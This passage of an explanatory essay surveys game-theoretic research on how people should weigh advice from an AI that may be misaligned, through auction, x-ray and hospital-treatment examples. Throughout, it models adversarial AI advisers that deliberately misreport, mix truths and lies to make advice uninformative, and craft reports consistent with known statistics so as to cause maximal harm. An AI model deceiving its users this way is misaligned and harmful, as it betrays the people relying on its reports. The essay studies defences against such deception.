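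Clipping reports serves the buyer better than discounting every report in proportion. At α = 0.8, a proportional discount would squeeze the whole scale from 0 to 1 evenly into the range from 0.326 to 0.674. An adversarial adviser could then do exactly as much damage as under clipping, because the most extreme bids are the same. But with an aligned adviser, the average squared gap between the bid and the adviser's belief would be 0.035, compared with 0.023 under clipping, because the proportional discount also distorts moderate reports.

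### Why the buyer needs no commitment

Dworczak and Smolin show that a buyer who announces this rule need not be tempted to abandon it on hearing a report of 99%. They construct a *trust region equilibrium*, in which the clipping rule and the adversarial adviser's strategy are each a best response to the other.

In this equilibrium, only aligned advisers send reports inside the region, so by Bayes' rule the buyer should take those reports at face value. Both types send reports outside it, in proportions that make the buyer's posterior after each report equal the region's nearest endpoint. In one such strategy for α = 0.8, an adversarial adviser who believes the painting has a 10% chance of being genuine reports about 85%. About 76% of the reports of 85% then come from aligned advisers and 24% from adversarial ones, so the buyer's posterior is about 0.76 × 0.85 + 0.24 × 0.10 = 0.67, the region's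 upper endpoint. Higher reports need a larger adversarial share to bring the posterior down to 0.67. Close to 100%, about two-thirds of the reports come from adversarial advisers, who believe the painting has close to a 50% chance of being genuine.

A buyer who expects this strategy and applies Bayes' rule will bid $674,000 after any high report, as the clipping rule requires. Since all high reports lead to the same bid, the adversarial adviser has no reason to change the mix. That is why, as Dworczak and Smolin put it, commitment has no value to the receiver. The biased adviser of the previous section, by contrast, would gain from being able to commit to the truth.

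The equilibrium also gives a way to check a proposed rule, because the rule is optimal if it is the best response, after every report, to some worst-case reporting strategy. Dworczak and Smolin prove that such a rule and strategy exist whenever there are finitely many possible beliefs and private signals, and they construct them directly for the two-state case with a continuous range of beliefs. Alonso and Padró i Miquel found a similar pattern in a model where two opposed parties manipulate news.

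Statisticians have long used a similar method on bad data. A standard test of which of two distributions produced a sample multiplies together the *likelihood ratios* of the observations, which measure how much better one distribution explains each observation than the other does. A single corrupted observation with an enormous ratio can decide the result. In 1965, Peter Huber proposed capping each ratio from above and below. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that, with the right caps, this test is the best possible against the worst contamination and is identical to the ordinary test between the two contaminated distributions that are hardest to tell apart. Those distributions play the same role in Huber's proof as the adversarial strategy does in the trust region equilibrium.

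### The doctor and the x-ray

Dworczak and Smolin illustrate their rule with a doctor who must decide whether a patient needs further tests. The doctor has interviewed the patient, and an AI has read a preliminary result such as an x-ray. Each forms a probability that the patient is sick, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The doctor's utility is 1 for sending a healthy patient home, r ≥ 1 for testing a sick patient, and 0 for either mistake.

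When r = 1, a doctor who could see the AI's true belief would do best to order tests whenever the two probabilities add up to at least 1. Averaged over what the doctor might privately believe, the payoff from acting optimally on the AI's belief m is 1 − m(1 − m). This is the bidder's payoff plus a constant, so the trust region is the same as the bidder's, even though the doctor faces a yes-or-no choice. This result depends on the doctor's private information. Without it, the doctor would have reason either to follow every report or to ignore them all, as the next section explains.

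At α = 0.75 the trust region runs from 0.36 to 0.64. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient is sick and the AI reports 95%. Taken at face value, the report would raise the combined probability to 89%, and the doctor would order tests. Clipped to 64%, it raises the probability to only 43%, and the doctor doesn't order them. With clipping, the AI can change the decision only when the doctor's own estimate is between 36% and 64%, which happens in 28% of cases. The doctor is right at least 76.7% of the time, compared with 75% without the AI and 83% with one that is certainly aligned. The possibility that the AI is misaligned therefore removes most of the improvement it could have made.

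Dworczak and Smolin point out that hospitals mostly use imaging AI in a similar way, as a second reader or to decide which scans need attention first. The FDA cleared one chest x-ray system, DrAid, for triage but not for deciding on its own. But ordinary error would justify the same limits, so this practice is weak evidence about misalignment.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows why a limit might help. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experienced readers had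 plenty of private information but often failed to use it. A limit, fixed in advance, on how far a suggestion could move them would have kept them closer to their own judgment. But the suggestions were categories, not probabilities, so the experiment can't show how well a limit on changes in probability would have worked.

### How the stakes move the region

Now suppose that catching an illness is worth four times as much as sending a healthy patient home, so r = 4. From these payoffs,

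U(m) = rm + (1 − m)² ÷ (rm + 1 − m)

(The March 2026 version of *Robust Trust* has a different expression, which must be a mistake, because it gives 0 when the patient is certainly healthy, although the doctor earns 1 in that case.) The doctor now loses 0.66 by acting on a belief of 0.2 when 0.8 is correct, but only 0.31 by acting on 0.8 when 0.2 is correct.

An adversarial adviser who is unsure about the patient will therefore do more harm by reporting good health. Low reports come from adversarial advisers more often than before, and high reports less often, so the doctor should clip low reports sooner and high ones later, which moves the whole trust region up. Dworczak and Smolin prove more generally that the region shifts toward beliefs at which the best action responds less to new information, as measured by the curvature of U.

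In this example the shift is tiny. At α = 0.8 the region moves from 0.326–0.674 to about 0.329–0.678, and even if r grows without limit, it reaches only about 0.330–0.681. The stakes have a much larger effect on when the doctor should act. With r = 4, the doctor should order tests once the chance of illness reaches 20%, rather than 50%. Someone with a lot to lose from one kind of mistake should mostly change the threshold for acting and can leave the trust region almost unchanged.

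### If the assumptions are wrong

The rule needs a value for α, and nobody can supply a reliable one, for the reasons given in the first section. But a moderately wrong value raises the worst-case error only slightly. Suppose the buyer uses the region for α = 0.8. If α is really 0.9, the worst-case error is 0.207, against 0.203 with the correct region. If α is really 0.7, the error is 0.243 instead of 0.239. The buyer would have done better to ignore the adviser only if α is below about 0.66. Because the worst-case payoff of any rule is linear in α, a buyer who is unsure about α can also use an average. For a single report, a buyer who thinks 0.7 and 0.9 equally likely should act exactly as if α were 0.8.

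Huber's caps have the same weakness because they depend on the share of contaminated data, as *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) points out. The paper offers a test that doesn't need that share and instead adds up a separate verdict from each observation, but a buyer with one report from one adviser has only one observation.

The receiver must also know how often an aligned adviser would hold each belief, because an extreme report is more credible when an aligned adviser would often have grounds for it. The table assumes that near-certainty is no more common than any other belief. An adviser that always knows the truth would report only 0 or 1, and the correct region would run from 1 − α to α, as in the yes-or-no auction. At α = 0.8, a report of certainty would justify a belief of 0.8 instead of 0.67.

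Choosing the wrong region again raises the worst-case error only moderately in this example. A buyer who clips at 0.326 and 0.674 when the adviser knows everything has a worst-case error of 0.176, compared with 0.160 for the right region. The opposite mistake, using 0.2 and 0.8 when beliefs are spread evenly, gives 0.236 instead of 0.225. But a user of a general-purpose AI may have little idea how much information it has about the question. Past reports are an imperfect guide, because they may mix honest beliefs with misaligned ones. The aligned adviser's probabilities must also be accurate. If it reports 95% on paintings that turn out to be genuine only 80% of the time, the buyer should correct the number to 80% before checking whether it falls in the region.

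The doctor gains little by hiding their own estimate from the AI. Dworczak and Smolin observe that a receiver in their model would never do better by disclosing its information. If an adversarial AI could see the doctor's estimate, it could tailor its report to each doctor. With r = 1 and α = 0.75, the doctor would then do best to follow the AI completely when the estimate was between 37% and 63% and to ignore it otherwise. But the guaranteed share of right decisions would fall only from 76.7% to 76.6%.

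The larger risk is that the user's private information isn't private, or isn't independent of the AI's advice. People often tell a chatbot what they think when they ask it a question, and by the time they decide, their view may partly come from its earlier answers. A doctor who reads the AI's draft before forming an opinion will count the AI's evidence twice, once in the clipped report and again in the estimate meant to check it. Clipping doesn't limit the AI's influence on that estimate.

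### When an aligned adviser is rightly certain

At α = 0.9, an aligned adviser who is 99% sure that a painting is genuine can only get the buyer to bid $762,000 for it, though it is worth $990,000 on average. A report of 77% and a report of 99.99% lead to the same bid, so the adviser can't show that this case is different from the rest.

The buyer clips 48% of an aligned adviser's reports at α = 0.9, but most of these are only slightly outside the trust region, and clipping loses only 11% of the value of the adviser's information. The loss is 28% at α = 0.8 and 72% at α = 0.6. These averages come from a decision in which small errors do little harm. If most of an adviser's value lies in a few urgent warnings, clipping may remove most of that value.

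Raising α extends the trust region slowly. When α is close to 1, the distance from the end of the region to certainty shrinks with the square root of 1 − α, the chance of misalignment. Cutting that chance by a factor of 100 therefore brings the limit only about ten times closer to certainty. The buyer would accept a report of 99% as given only if the chance of misalignment were no more than about one in 7,400.

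If the only worry is honest error, confident reports are the ones to follow. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that turn several agents' calibrated probabilities into one yes-or-no answer. Any rule that never does worse than the least accurate agent must essentially always defer to the same agent. The exception is when another agent is completely certain, because a calibrated probability of 0 or 1 is never wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar result from an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy in that study lets the AI decide when it is confident and leaves uncertain cases to people, who also see the AI's prediction.

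Dworczak and Smolin reach nearly the opposite rule, because a misaligned adviser can also claim to be certain. Automating the confident cases gives such an adviser full control over the decisions where it can do the most harm, but clipping confident reports gives up much of what automation offers. The choice depends on whether the chance of misalignment is large compared with the error rate of confident reports. If an AI's confident answers are wrong one time in a hundred and the chance that it is adversarial is one in a million, honest error is the main problem and clipping protects against very little. If the chance is one in ten, a low error rate on past cases is little reassurance, because an adversarial adviser may have been waiting for this case to mislead.

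Other evidence can take the receiver beyond the limit. At α = 0.9, if the buyer's own judgment is right four times in five and also favors genuine, combining it with a clipped report of 0.762 gives a belief of about 0.93 that the painting is genuine. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that organisations could decide beforehand which outputs to use directly, and send the rest for further tests, a second reading or a person's approval. An extreme report would then at least prompt someone to look for evidence that could justify it. But the buyer can only clip the report, because the painting is about to come up for sale and there is nobody else to ask.

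## How likely alignment must be before advice helps

In the bidding example, the trust region narrows as α falls, and at α = 0.5 only the prior remains. Dworczak and Smolin call this kind of cutoff the *minimal viable alignment*. When α is at or below it, an adversarial sender can misreport so that no report changes the receiver's belief, but when α is above it, the receiver learns something however the sender misreports.

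For yes-or-no answers, the cutoff is one half. Aligned advisers say "yes" to every genuine painting and to no fakes, which makes "yes" more frequent for genuine paintings by α. Adversarial advisers can reduce that difference by at most 1 − α, which they do by always lying, so they can cancel it only if 1 − α is at least as large as α. With two states, the cutoff is still one half when the adviser has only partial evidence, because a misaligned adviser can reverse what the evidence means but can't strengthen it. The prior doesn't affect the cutoff either, because jamming makes each report equally frequent in every state.

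### Doing the opposite of the advice

If α is 0.3, the adviser is probably misaligned, but doing the opposite of what it recommends guarantees the buyer nothing. Reversing the advice would be right 70% of the time if misaligned advisers always lied, but an adversarial adviser who expects the reversal will tell the truth. Aligned advisers tell the truth too, so the buyer would be wrong every time. Following the advice guarantees being right 30% of the time, and tossing a coin guarantees 50%.

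The buyer doesn't gain by keeping secret whether they will follow or reverse the advice. As in the earlier case with α at 0.4, an adversarial adviser can mix true and false answers so that either choice succeeds half the time. Even a buyer who knew the mix would do no better than a coin toss.

Reversing the advice does work against a fixed error. A classifier trained with swapped labels will keep labeling fakes as genuine however the buyer uses its answers, so a buyer who knows about the swap should reverse them. A low α alone is not evidence of this kind of error.

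### Three possible painters

Now suppose the buyer wants to know who painted the picture. A master, a pupil and a later forger are equally likely, and the adviser knows which of them it was. The buyer's payoff is 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise. When α is 0.4, the adviser's answer to this question has some value, although a yes-or-no answer from an adversarial adviser would be worthless.

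The misaligned adviser has two lies to choose from each time, and it has to vary them. If it always said "pupil" for the master's work, "forger" for the pupil's and "master" for the forger's, the buyer could decode the answers and be right 60% of the time. So it names each wrong painter half the time. For three hundred paintings, a hundred by each painter, the reports are:

| Report | Master's work | Pupil's work | Forger's work |
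|---|---|---|---|
| "Master" | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| "Pupil" | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| "Forger" | 30 | 30 | 40 |

After hearing "master", the buyer assigns a probability of 40% to the master and 30% to each of the others. A buyer who follows the report is right 40% of the time, compared with 33% without it. At α = 1/3, every number in the table would be 33⅓, and the reports would carry no information. If α is below 1/3, the misaligned adviser keeps the reports uninformative by sometimes telling the truth.

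If the probability of alignment is 0.4, a misaligned adviser can't make the reports uninformative, whatever scheme it uses. It would have to make each report equally frequent whoever painted the picture. Aligned advisers alone would report "master" for 40% of the master's paintings, so "master" would have to make up at least 40% of the reports on the other painters' work too. The same is true of "pupil" and "forger", so the three shares would add up to at least 120%, which is impossible. With N states that the adviser knows exactly, this argument puts the cutoff for the probability of alignment at 1/N.

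Dworczak and Smolin conclude that when there are many possible states, AI advice can be valuable even if alignment is very unlikely. If there were ten equally likely painters, a buyer with α = 0.4 would be right 40% of the time instead of 10%. The gain is small when α is close to the cutoff, so at α = 0.12 the buyer would be right 12% of the time. As with yes-or-no answers, the advice may not change the decision if the prior strongly favors one state.

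### What makes information hard to jam

The cutoff depends less on the number of states than on how many the adviser can tell apart. An adviser who recognizes the master's work but can't distinguish the pupil's from the forger's can report only two things, so the cutoff goes back up to one half. Lower accuracy doesn't raise the cutoff. If the adviser's own attribution is right only 60% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two painters, the cutoff is still one third, although at α = 0.4 the buyer is now right only 36% of the time.

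Dworczak and Smolin prove that the cutoff for N states lies between 1/N and 1/2, and that every value in that range is the cutoff for some adviser. To find a particular adviser's cutoff, they set up a table with a row for each belief the adviser may hold and a column for each belief it may report. Each entry is the probability of that report given that belief, averaged over aligned and misaligned senders. The entries can't be negative, each row must add up to 1, and the entries where report and belief match must be at least α, because aligned senders are truthful. Jamming adds the condition that every report is equally frequent in every state. The cutoff is the largest α for which such a table exists. All the conditions are linear, so a computer can easily find the cutoff by linear programming.

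The cutoff can stay at one half even with many states. Suppose the adviser never knows the painter and its evidence comes in six equally common kinds. Three kinds each point toward a different painter, giving that painter a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/4. The other three each point away from a different painter, giving that painter 1/6 and each of the others 5/12. A misaligned adviser can report "toward the master" when its evidence points away from the master, and vice versa. At α = 1/2, a report of "toward the master" is equally likely to come from an adviser who puts the master at 1/2 and from one who puts the master at 1/6, so the probability after the report is their average, 1/3, which is the same as the prior.

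Jamming is easy here because each belief has an equally common mirror image on the other side of the prior. In an example from Dworczak and Smolin, beliefs are spread evenly in all directions around the prior, and the cutoff is one half for any number of states. Certainty that the painter is the master has no mirror image, because that would require a probability below zero. To cancel it, a misaligned AI must spread its lies over all the other painters, so jamming requires a higher probability of misalignment.

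### When there are only two actions

A low cutoff helps only a receiver who can act on the finer information. Dworczak and Smolin show that if the buyer can only bid or pass and has no private information, the adviser can't help at any α below one half, even with a thousand possible painters. The exact cutoff depends on the stakes.

Let passing pay nothing, and let v be the expected payoff from bidding, given what the adviser believes. G is the average of v over all cases, with zero in place of v wherever bidding would lose. L is the average loss from bidding, with zero wherever bidding would gain. The cutoff is

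max(L, G) ÷ (L + G)

Suppose that half the lots are genuine and the adviser knows which. Buying a genuine one earns $2,000 and buying a fake loses $4,000. In thousands of dollars, G = ½ × 2 = 1 and L = ½ × 4 = 2. Without advice the buyer passes, because bidding on everything would lose $1,000 a lot on average. An aligned adviser recommends only the genuine lots, which earns the buyer G. An adversarial one recommends only the fakes, which costs L. Following the advice therefore pays at least

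α × 1 − (1 − α) × 2 = 3α − 2

which is positive when α is above 2/3. At α = 0.7 the buyer can count on an average of only $100 a lot, compared with $1,000 from an adviser who is certain to be aligned. If G were larger than L, the buyer would bid on everything by default, and the same comparison would give a cutoff of G/(L + G).

The buyer should follow every report if the probability that the adviser is aligned is above the cutoff, and ignore them all if it is below. Bidding only on the most confident recommendations is no safer. As long as one report leads to a bid and another to a pass, a misaligned adviser can bring about whichever is worse, so ignoring some of the reports only wastes good advice from aligned advisers. Following the advice some of the time doesn't help either, because the payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from always and never following it.

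Under the formula, the buyer in the first section, for whom a fake was four times as bad as a missed opportunity, has a cutoff of 4/5 and so did not act on a "yes" at α = 0.7. The cutoff can be much higher when the default choice is already good. Suppose the doctor for whom catching an illness is worth four times as much as sending a healthy patient home has no estimate of their own, and so tests everyone by default. An aligned AI would add only 0.1 per patient by sparing some healthy people a test, while an adversarial one could subtract 1.6 by getting the doctor to send sick people home. The cutoff is therefore 1.6/1.7, or about 0.94. A doctor with the private information described in the previous section can gain at any α above one half, though only slightly when α is close to one half.

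### Trusting an agent with any problem

Someone who hands all their decisions to an AI will eventually meet a problem with more lopsided stakes than these. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) call handing over all decisions *universal delegation*. A person should be willing to do it only if, in every possible decision problem, they expect the AI's choice to be at least as good as any option they could pick themselves.

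This is a demanding condition even if the agent has the same values as the person. Herrmann and colleagues use an earlier result by Dorst and others that it requires *total trust*, meaning that whenever the person learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the person must expect it to be at least t too. If the values may differ, the agent must also prefer one act to another whenever the person would strictly prefer it after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants.

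The proof shows that a single bad case is enough to violate this condition, however unlikely that case is. Suppose that in one possible case the agent would choose an act that the person, knowing the agent's beliefs and aims, would reject for a better one. If the person must choose between two plans that differ only in that case, delegating loses something there and gains nothing elsewhere, so the person shouldn't delegate this problem. An agent with even a one-in-a-million chance of being adversarial therefore violates the condition.

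The two-action formula also implies that no α below 1 is high enough for every problem, because L can be any multiple of G. With α at 0.999, for example, following the advice is a mistake whenever L is more than 999 times G.

Trusting an agent with a particular kind of problem is much easier to justify. The person only needs to expect better results on average across the problems likely to come up, and the agent's greater skill can make up for its different aims. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people already delegate this way, for instance when they let a financial adviser invest their money for fees they would rather not pay.

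An agent may also have access to better opportunities, which Herrmann and colleagues call *reach*. In their example, Alice can choose whether to open each of three boxes with uncertain contents, and Bob can do the same with those three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values, but Bob averages 1.90 a box and Alice 0.67. Alice would gain from delegating to Bob even if he charged 1 per box. She could also gain from delegating to someone who wanted to hurt her, if his worst option was better for her than her best one. But reach can do harm if the agent has access to much worse options than the person does.

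These results don't conflict with a cutoff of one half or less, because the premises differ. Dworczak and Smolin's receiver faces one known decision, keeps control of it, and can limit the response to a report or ignore the report. The person in universal delegation accepts whatever the agent chooses, in problems that may have been the worst possible ones for that agent. Herrmann and colleagues also let the person assign probabilities to what the agent believes and wants, whereas Dworczak and Smolin assume the worst about every misaligned sender. Reach matters only when the agent acts, so an adviser who reports on a painting, for example, doesn't add to the buyer's options.

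Keeping control can be valuable even when the agent shares the person's values. Herrmann and colleagues describe such an agent that is underconfident, putting the chance of rain at 60% when it will rain and 40% when it won't. A person who starts at 50% and knows this does well to let the agent decide any bet on rain. But the agent turns down a bet that costs 90 cents and pays $1 if it rains, even when it will rain. A person who only asked for the agent's estimate would hear "60%", conclude that it will rain, and take the bet.

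### Where α could come from

These cutoffs are useful only to someone who has some idea of α, which nobody can look up. In the September 2025 version of Fudenberg and Liang's paper, the best design depends on the designer's beliefs about the AI's reliability, so the designer has to judge how reliable it is.

Counting the aims a system might have and treating them as equally likely gives a probability of alignment that depends on how one divides up the aims. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inside the circle is 1/3 if one picks its endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the center along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. Similarly, α is 1/2 if "aligned" and "misaligned" are equally likely,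 but 1/4 if "aligned", "biased", "pushes one action" and "adversarial" are equally likely. With three possible painters, the advice is useful at α = 1/2 and worthless at α = 1/4, even though the AI is the same.

Tests and past behavior are better evidence, but they too will usually narrow α only to a range, which is often enough. Suppose someone is confident only that α is between 0.6 and 0.8. If they are the buyer, they should listen to the AI, because the cutoff for naming one of three painters is 1/3. The doctor with no estimate of their own should not listen, since α would have to be at least 0.94. It therefore makes sense to work out the cutoff first and then ask whether α is above it, which is easier than finding the exact value of α.

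The choice is hard when the cutoff falls inside the range, as 2/3 does in the example with L = 2 and G = 1. Following the advice guarantees an average of $400 a lot if α is 0.8 but risks an average loss of $200 a lot if α is 0.6. For any fixed rule, the worst-case payoff never falls as α rises, because an honest report can't be worse for the receiver than the most harmful one. A buyer who wants a guarantee over the whole range should therefore act as if α were 0.6 and ignore the adviser. If the buyer instead thinks the two ends are equally likely, they should use the average of 0.7 and follow the advice, for an expected $100 a lot.

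Using the low end of the range for α assumes the worst about both how likely misalignment is and what a misaligned adviser would do. If the range is wide enough, this rules out almost any advice. Using the low end may still be right if a large loss would ruin the buyer, or if the range comes from the company that sells the adviser and has a reason to make α look high.

Fudenberg and Liang let a designer decide how much risk to accept without first choosing α. The June 2026 version of their paper sets out which combinations of best-case and worst-case payoffs the designer can achieve. In the April version, they found that when there is no limit on how well the AI's data can predict whether treatment will succeed, every increase in the best-case payoff lowers the worst-case payoff by the same amount. A designer who then weights the best case by α should accept more risk only if α is above one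 half. The designer's choice of risk therefore still roughly indicates what they believe about α, even if they never state it.

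## Reports that must agree with known statistics

A receiver who can't determine α can still reject reports that contradict a known statistic, such as the share of an auction house's lots that are fake or how often a treatment works. How well this protects the receiver depends on which lies are consistent with the statistic.

### What a sender can change unseen

Lin and Liu (2024), in *Credible Persuasion*, study a sender that announces a reporting rule the receiver can't inspect. The receiver sees only how often each message comes up. For example, an employer can see what share of a university's students get an A, but not whether the right students got one. The sender can break its rule without the receiver noticing, as long as each message stays as frequent as before. Lin and Liu call a rule "credible" if the sender can't gain from any such change, given how the receiver responds to each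 message.

Their first example is a used-car dealer. Suppose the dealer has 100 cars, 30 good and 70 bad. Buyers gain 1 from a good car and lose 1 from a bad one, so they buy only if a car is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer gets 2 for any sale, 1 for an unsold good car and nothing for an unsold bad one. It announces that it will pass the 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones, and fail the other 40. Half of the passed cars are good, which is just enough for buyers to buy them.

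The dealer can do better by failing all the good cars and passing 60 bad ones. Buyers still see 60 passes and 40 fails, but the dealer now keeps 30 good cars and its total payoff rises from 120 to 150. Buyers who foresee this will ignore the grades. Lin and Liu show that no other grading rule would work either. If one grade led to a sale and another didn't, the dealer could always gain by swapping the grades of good cars that have the first and bad cars that have the second.

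The result differs for a school that grades 30 strong and 70 weak students in the same proportions but gets 2 for placing a strong student in a job, 1 for placing a weak one and nothing otherwise. Swapping strong students for weak ones would lower its payoff, so its grades are credible. Lin and Liu prove that a rule with more than two messages is credible only if the sender cannot gain from any cycle of swaps. Such a cycle moves some cases from each message to the next, and from the last message back to the first.

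Visible frequencies therefore help against some misaligned senders but not others. A sender that pushes one action whatever the state gains nothing from swapping which cases get which message, so any rule it announces is credible, though it also has no reason to keep to the rule. Without visible frequencies, its messages would be uninformative. An adversarial sender gains from every swap that misleads the receiver, so it can't credibly announce any useful rule.

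Even a credible rule may be worth nothing to the receiver. The school's 60 passing students include 30 strong and 30 weak ones. If a strong student is worth 1 to an employer and a weak one −1, the employer gains nothing by hiring all 60. It would do better to set the number of passes itself. If it allowed only 30, the school would give them to the 30 strong students, and the employer would gain 30. Lin and Liu relate their work to *quota mechanisms* of this kind, which fix how many times the sender can use each message.

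A quota works best on a large batch. Lin and Liu show that their results hold approximately for a large but finite number of cases. Chance matters more in small batches. If one lot in ten is fake on average, the number of fakes among two hundred lots will typically differ from twenty by three or four, and even an honest adviser who must name exactly twenty will mislabel about that many. With a single painting, an answer of "yes" or "no" can't contradict a known frequency, so a receiver who will get only one report needs it to cover many cases.

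### A table that has to add up

In the September 2025 version of *Friend or Foe*, the AI gives a report of this kind. A hospital is considering a risky treatment that it knows would help a share p of the patients and harm the rest. The hospital's utility is 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating one who is harmed, and 0 for not treating, so it treats anyone whose chance of benefiting is at least one half.

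The hospital can also record another attribute of each patient, such as a blood marker. It knows how many patients have the marker, but not how the marker relates to the need for treatment. The AI does know, and it reports what share of patients with the marker, and what share of those without it, would benefit from treatment. Formally, it reports a joint distribution of the attribute and the need for treatment. The hospital then treats each group whose reported share is at least one half. A buyer at the auction could use the same method by asking what share of paintings on relined canvas are genuine, and what share of the others are, and then checking the back of the painting to see whether it has been relined.

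Fudenberg and Liang call a report *admissible* if it agrees with what the hospital already knows. Let f(x) be the known share of patients with attribute value x, and r(x) the reported share of those patients who would benefit. The report must satisfy

Σ f(x) × r(x) = p

If the hospital knows the success rate for separate groups, such as age brackets, the condition must hold within each group. An aligned AI reports the truth. The misaligned AI sends the admissible report that does the most harm. The admissible changes to the truth are the same ones that Lin and Liu's sender can make undetected, but Lin and Liu's receiver knows the sender's aims, and the hospital doesn't know the AI's.

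What the hospital controls is which attribute the AI gets to use. Fudenberg and Liang assume that there are so many possible attributes that the hospital can find one that splits the patients in any proportions it likes. It judges each attribute by two payoffs. In the best case, the AI is honest and the attribute turns out to be as helpful as it could be. In the worst case, the AI lies and the facts are as unfavorable as they could be. The hospital weights the best case by α and the worst by 1 − α. (The paper itself uses α for the weight on the worst case.)

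### The 40/60 example

Suppose the treatment would help 40 of 100 patients, so p = 0.4. Without the AI, the hospital treats nobody. The hospital now gives the AI a marker that 40 of the 100 patients have.

In the best case, the patients with the marker are exactly those who would benefit, and the AI reports this. The hospital treats those 40, and its average payoff is 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the same patients would benefit, but the AI reports that nobody with the marker would and that two-thirds of the other 60 would. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the table adds up. The hospital treats the 60, the treatment harms all of them, and the average payoff is −0.6.

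Knowing the total did not protect the hospital here, because an admissible report could still lead to the worst possible outcome, in which the hospital treated all 60 patients whom the treatment would harm and nobody else.

The known total does protect the hospital if fewer patients have the marker. If only 19 have it, the AI would have to report that at least 40.5 of the other 81 would benefit to get them treated, and the hospital knows that only 40 patients in total would. The AI can therefore influence only whether the 19 are treated. The payoff is 0.19 if all of them would benefit and the AI says so, and −0.19 if none would but the AI says they all would. Without the known total, the AI could have had the 81 treated when 60 of them would be harmed and only 21 would benefit, for a payoff of −0.39.

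This protection ends once 20 patients have the marker, because the AI can then report that none of them would benefit and that exactly half of the other 80 would, and the hospital will treat the 80. The worst case drops to −0.4. The hospital should therefore pick a marker that just under 20% of patients have, which gives payoffs of nearly 0.2 and −0.2. Fudenberg and Liang call this the *hedge point*. The *trust point* is the 40% marker, and at the *distrust point* the AI gets no attribute.

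| Choice | Share with the marker | Worst case | Best case | Weighted payoff | Best choice if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | α is below 1/2 |
| Hedge | just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4α − 0.2 | α is between 1/2 and 2/3 |
| Trust | 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 | α − 0.6 | α is above 2/3 |

Weighting the two cases by α and 1 − α, trusting the AI fully is worth 0.4α − 0.6(1 − α) = α − 0.6 per patient, and hedging is worth 0.2α − 0.2(1 − α) = 0.4α − 0.2. Trusting is better than hedging when 0.6α > 0.4, or α > 2/3, and hedging is better than ignoring the AI when α > 1/2. At α = 0.6, trusting the AI fully is worth no more than ignoring it, while hedging is worth 0.04 per patient.

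Markers between these sizes are never worth using. A marker that 30% of patients have gives a best case of 0.3 and a worst case of −0.5. A hospital that tossed a coin to choose between the hedge and trust points would average the same 0.3 in the best case but only −0.4 in the worst. (An example in the paper implies a worst case of −0.7 for the 30% marker, which must be a slip, because a formula in the appendix gives −0.5.)

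### Why the liar sometimes has a second option

The AI can get a share q of the patients treated only if it can report that at least half of them would benefit, so q/2 must be at most p. For perfect targeting, the marker must single out a share p of the patients. A misaligned AI can then always recommend those patients. It can recommend the remaining 1 − p instead if and only if (1 − p)/2 is at most p, which means p is at least 1/3.

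If p = 0.25 and 25 of every 100 patients have a marker, the AI can't get the other 75 treated, because it would have to report that at least 37.5 of them would benefit, and the known total is only 25. At worst, it can get the 25 with the marker treated when none of them would benefit. The best and worst cases are therefore 0.25 and −0.25, so the hospital should trust the AI fully if α is above 0.5 and ignore it otherwise. If the hospital didn't know the total, the worst case would be −0.75, and α would have to be above 0.75.

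The reverse happens when p is above 2/3. The hospital then treats everyone by default, and the AI can only persuade it to leave some patients untreated. When p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the known total leaves so much doubt about who would benefit that a lying AI can name either group as the one that would.

For p between 1/3 and 1/2, the general payoffs are:

- at the hedge point, 1 − 2p in the best case and −(1 − 2p) in the worst
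- at the trust point, p in the best case and −(1 − p) in the worst

Full trust beats hedging when α is above p/(4p − 1), which is 0.875 at p = 0.35 and about 0.56 at p = 0.45. The hedge also shrinks as p approaches one half, from 30% of patients at p = 0.35 to 10% at p = 0.45. At one half, hedging is impossible because the AI can get every patient without the marker treated, however few patients have it.

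### Why small groups limit the harm

The hospital can only limit how many patients a marker lets the AI affect, because it doesn't know what proper use of the marker would be and so can't enforce it. If p is 0.3 and the hospital is willing to mistreat at most 10% of its patients, it can give the AI one marker that 10% of them have, or several rarer ones that add up to 10%. Either way, the known total keeps the AI from getting the other 90% treated.

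A more detailed attribute can make the worst case worse. Suppose that p is 0.25 and the hospital replaces the 25% marker with a blood type that splits the patients into four equal quarters. The best case is still 0.25, when everyone in one quarter would benefit and no one else would. But a liar can now report that half the patients in each of two other quarters would benefit, which adds up to the required 25 in a hundred. The hospital then treats all 50 patients in those two quarters and the treatment harms every one of them, so the worst case doubles to −0.5.

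Fudenberg and Liang prove that, within a group, the hospital never needs an attribute with more than two values. Suppose an honest AI would use a finer attribute to choose some share of patients to treat. A two-valued attribute that marks just that share does as well in the best case and gives a lying AI fewer combinations to choose from. They note that this argument fails if the AI might also be partly aligned, like a biased adviser.

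### Several groups of patients

Most hospitals know more than one success rate. Because payoffs add up across groups, the hospital can choose separately for each, and the best and worst cases for the whole population are the weighted sums. Suppose there are 300 patients in three groups of a hundred, and the treatment would help 20 patients in the first group, 52 in the second and 65 in the third. (Fudenberg and Liang use the last two rates in an example of their own.)

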